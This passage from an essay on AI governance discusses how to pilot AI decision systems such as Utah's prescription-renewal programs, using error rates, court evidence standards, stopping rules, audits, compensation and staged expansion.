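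Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects that companies are choosing their own benchmarks, persuading regulators to accept them, and promising to study performance after release. He or she wants developers to measure the risks before anyone is exposed to them. Doctronic could have done more of this by running the program on several hundred old renewal requests and asking independent doctors with the full medical records to judge its answers. That would have exposed nobody to harm. It wouldn't have shown who would sign up for the service or how accurately they would answer its questions, so a closely supervised pilot would still have been useful.

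### When courts ask for an error rate

American courts ask more directly about error rates. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. It suggested they consider the method's "known or potential" error rate, along with whether anyone had tested the method, whether scientists had reviewed and accepted it, and whether there were standards for using it. The Court set no maximum error rate, and a judge can admit evidence without a measured rate if the other factors are convincing. Still, a judge applying *Daubert* to the voice check in the English-test affair would have had good reason to ask for its error rate, which nobody knew.

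Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets requirements for expert witnesses, which a party might try to avoid by presenting a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to that output, with an exception for basic scientific instruments, according to Law360. A judge might have to decide whether the training data were representative, whether the other side had enough access to examine the program, and whether anybody had validated it in sufficiently similar circumstances, according to papers on the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' proposal (2025). Doctronic's urgent-care study would probably fail on the last point if somebody offered it as proof that Doctronic's renewals were reliable.

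Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that the judiciary's Standing Committee sent it back for revision and further study in June 2026. According to Williams (2026), in the same article, the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also called the rule redundant, and that the advisory committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026.

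A court can be strict about evidence because it can usually decide a case without any particular piece of it. But a hospital that rejects a program still has to make the same decisions, and its staff make errors too. If the law required a known error rate before any use, nobody could adopt a system whose error rate can only be measured in use. Courts also make the party relying on a method show that it works, and this practice is worth copying. A hospital or regulator could require the developer to test a system on cases like the real ones before a pilot, then use the pilot to make the final estimate of its error rate.

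### Conditions for going ahead

Limiting the number of cases limits the damage even if nobody knows the error rate. In the benefits office's pilot, the program could be expected to make at most 350 more errors than the staff would, compared with 7,000 if the office adopted it for everyone. But small pilots miss rare failures, and organisations tend to make them safer by choosing easy cases. August AI, which plans its own renewal pilot in Utah, will start with the lower-risk drugs on a list of about 148, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. This is sensible, but success with allergy tablets is weak evidence about blood thinners. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once its system has proved safe on the present list, but it would need a new pilot for those.

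An organisation can take more risks while learning if it can undo the harm. But errors that look reversible often aren't. The Home Office could give a student's visa back, but not the years of study lost in the meantime. Allowing AI only where harm is reversible would also rule it out in areas such as driving, where people already die under current practice. When harm is permanent, it is more reasonable to make the other conditions stricter than to forbid the system.

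A pilot tests a program only if someone observes the outcomes, but the observations don't have to be perfect. Reviewers who noticed only half of the errors in the office's 5,000 cases would still find about 25 if the program's error rate was 1%, and 300 if it was 12%. Missed errors can mislead the office when the program's rate is closer to the staff's. If the program was wrong in 8% of cases, the same reviewers would report 4%, and the program would seem to beat the staff's true rate of 5%. The office can avoid this by having the reviewers judge some of the staff's decisions too.

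Requiring visible outcomes would exclude AI from decisions such as bail, where some outcomes never appear. This objection to the requirement has some merit, because the staff's decisions there are equally hard to check. But people can at least ask a judge for reasons and challenge them, and the pilot would not reveal whether an opaque system was worse.

Random audits continue to provide evidence about the system after the pilot ends, but they are expensive and will probably miss very rare errors. Their value also depends on who carries them out. Doctronic's own doctors have reviewed its program. In another Utah pilot, where Nolla Health's program prescribes acne creams, a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews.

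A stopping rule states in advance which results will end the pilot or prevent its expansion. Without one, people who have put money and reputation into a system can find a reason to continue after almost any result. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to report how often doctors agree with the program but sets no minimum, so its supporters can treat either 91% or 97% as a success. Legion, another company renewing prescriptions in Utah, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short of Legion's first threshold, though the two companies may count agreement differently.

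Fixed rules sometimes give the wrong answer. If doctors would disagree with a program 1% of the time in the long run, it has an 11% chance of failing Legion's first test by bad luck. If they would disagree 3% of the time, it has a 13% chance of passing. A rule can also leave out a danger that nobody foresaw. These are good reasons to treat a rule as a minimum. If the program fails, the expansion should halt until somebody has investigated, but nobody should be obliged to continue just because it passes.

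A stopping rule only works if the office keeps enough trained staff to take over from the program. This is expensive, especially if the program works well and the staff have little to do, and their skills may fade. One compromise is to keep giving them a random 5% of cases, which keeps them in practice and provides a continuing comparison with the program. If they are wrong in 5% of those cases and the program would be wrong in 1%, this causes 200 extra errors in every 100,000 cases overall. The fallback must also be able to cope with everything failing at once. Waymo had people available to help its cars during the San Francisco power failure, but not enough of them.

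Appeals and compensation are partly a matter of fairness, since people in a pilot take a risk that will benefit others, but they also give the company a financial reason to prevent errors. Doctronic's agreement with Utah leaves patients free to sue, but the company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the denial and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

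Neither appeals nor compensation can replace an audit. Most people whose insurers deny them care never appeal, and a patient who has a stroke may not connect it with a prescription renewal two months earlier. Companies can fairly object to paying for every error their system makes if the staff it replaces never paid for theirs, because this could keep out a system that would reduce errors overall. The better solution is to compensate victims whether the error was made by the system or by staff.

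### When the harm is permanent

If an error can kill someone, the most important conditions are those that work before the harm occurs. Limited exposure matters most because it protects people even when everyone's estimate of the risk is wrong. An appeal cannot help a patient who has died. The company still owes the family compensation, and the prospect of paying it may make the company more careful, but that prospect doesn't make the first death less likely if the company doesn't know about the fault.

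The zero-failure bound of 3/n gives a rough idea of how quickly to expand. If n independent cases have produced no fatal error and the next stage contains m similar ones, the expected number of deaths at that bound is

m × 3/n = 3m/n

An organisation that has completed 1,000 cases without a death and then takes on another 1,000 should therefore allow for about three deaths, or about 30 if it takes on 10,000. Expanding in small steps keeps the number down, provided there is enough time between steps to discover any deaths.

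Utah's plan starts with 250 patients and then adds 1,000 more. Even if none of the first 250 suffers serious harm, the formula allows for 12 serious injuries in the second stage. The actual number would very probably be much lower, since these are familiar drugs that the patients have already taken. But because doctors approve the first 250 patients' renewals, that record is less informative about what happens when the program acts before a doctor has reviewed its decision. In the second stage, much depends on how quickly doctors review the renewals. A doctor who reviews one the next day may be able to phone the patient before the drug does any damage, whereas a review a month later mainly protects other people.

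The stopping rule also has to respond to something other than deaths. In Utah it could count near misses, meaning renewals that a doctor blocked as dangerous. Two or three of these among the first 250 patients would be a strong reason not to let the program act first. But the count would leave out any danger that both the doctors and the program missed.

Some systems can't be introduced in small steps. A program that controls a national power grid could cause a disaster on its first day, and a fallback that takes an hour to start would be too slow. The operator can first run the program without letting it control the grid and compare its instructions with those of the existing controls. It can also block dangerous instructions by putting a simple device between the program and the grid that engineers can verify separately. If neither is possible, waiting has its greatest option value, because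 the first serious error could do the damage that a pilot is meant to prevent.
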